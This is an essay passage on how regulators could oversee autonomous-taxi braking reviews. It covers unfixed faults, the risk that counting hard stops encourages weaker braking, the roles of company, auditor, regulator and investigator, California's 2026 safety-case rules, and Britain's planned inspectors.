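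A review may also find a fault that nobody fixes. Cruise's staff knew within hours that its car had dragged the pedestrian, but the rest of the fleet kept driving for three weeks. Ratiu and colleagues list late or ineffective responses among the ways a system of indicators can fail. Companies can reasonably leave some faults unfixed, because making the software less likely to brake for cats might also make it slower to brake for children. But they should record why they accepted each fault. A regulator could then ask how many confirmed faults were still unfixed after 90 days, and why.

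The most dangerous possibility is that counting hard stops encourages companies to make their vehicles brake less. Uber suppressed braking before the Tempe crash to avoid false alarms, though no regulator was counting its hard stops. There is no public evidence yet that reporting has had this effect, and California's braking reports are too new to show it. Companies would also have a strong reason not to reduce braking, since one serious crash can do them far more damage than a long list of hard stops. That is some protection, but the extra crashes might be rare enough that a company could raise its threshold for braking and see no harm for months.

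A regulator can reduce the incentive by never setting a limit on hard stops alone. It should consider them alongside very close encounters with people, whether or not the taxi braked. If hard stops fall and close encounters rise, the company has probably made its software too slow to brake. The regulator could also ask for data on stops just below the reporting threshold. A cluster of stops lasting 0.4 to 0.5 seconds might mean the company had tuned its software to California's half-second rule, although releasing the brakes early after a false alarm can be good driving. Someone would have to examine the recordings to tell the difference.

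### Who should check the reviewers

A company's own reviewers, a paid auditor and a public body have different advantages.

| Who reviews | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Has all the data and can change the software quickly | Judges its own work |
| A third-party auditor | Can recheck verdicts without having written the software | May depend on the company for payment and access |
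| A regulator, on request | Can demand answers and restrict a permit | Has to know what to ask for, and may ask too late |
| A public incident investigator | Can look for causes without having approved the vehicle | Usually starts after something has gone wrong |

Auditors often check a process rather than individual decisions. Waymo says that a third-party audit found its remote assistance programme in line with the industry's best practices. A similar audit of braking reviews would be useful, but it might confirm only that the company examines every sudden stop within a week, not that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. To test the verdicts, the auditor needs the recordings and should choose which stops to check.

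California's 2026 deployment rules require an applicant to give the DMV a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, but not all the supporting evidence, which the DMV says may be "highly technical and voluminous". The applicant must describe evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV does not prescribe a standard such as UL 4600, because it recognizes several approaches to safety.

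The flexibility is sensible while the technology is changing, but it makes the department's job harder. An applicant also submits its braking events from the past year, but the rules list these separately from the safety case and don't set an acceptable rate of false braking. The department should ask each applicant which claim in its safety case it tests with the braking events, what threshold it uses and what it did when it exceeded the threshold. The company could answer in a few pages, and the department could then request the recordings behind a random sample of the company's verdicts.

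Money may be an obstacle to review. SFCTA notes that safety cases often run to hundreds of pages. It calculated that the department's staff cost $250 an hour, so the $3,275 deployment fee in the April 2025 draft would pay for about 13 hours of their time. It also asked for safety cases to be resubmitted at least once a year, since many small software changes can add up to a large one that no outsider has reviewed. This is a good idea, particularly for a company that never asks to change its permit.

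Britain plans to have public inspectors as well. They won't assign blame, so engineers may be more willing to explain a mistake to them. The inspectors also won't have to defend an earlier decision to approve the vehicle. Britain has not yet fully implemented the Automated Vehicles Act, so there is no record of how well the inspectors work. How much they help with false braking will depend partly on whether they examine groups of hard stops that hurt nobody, or only crashes.
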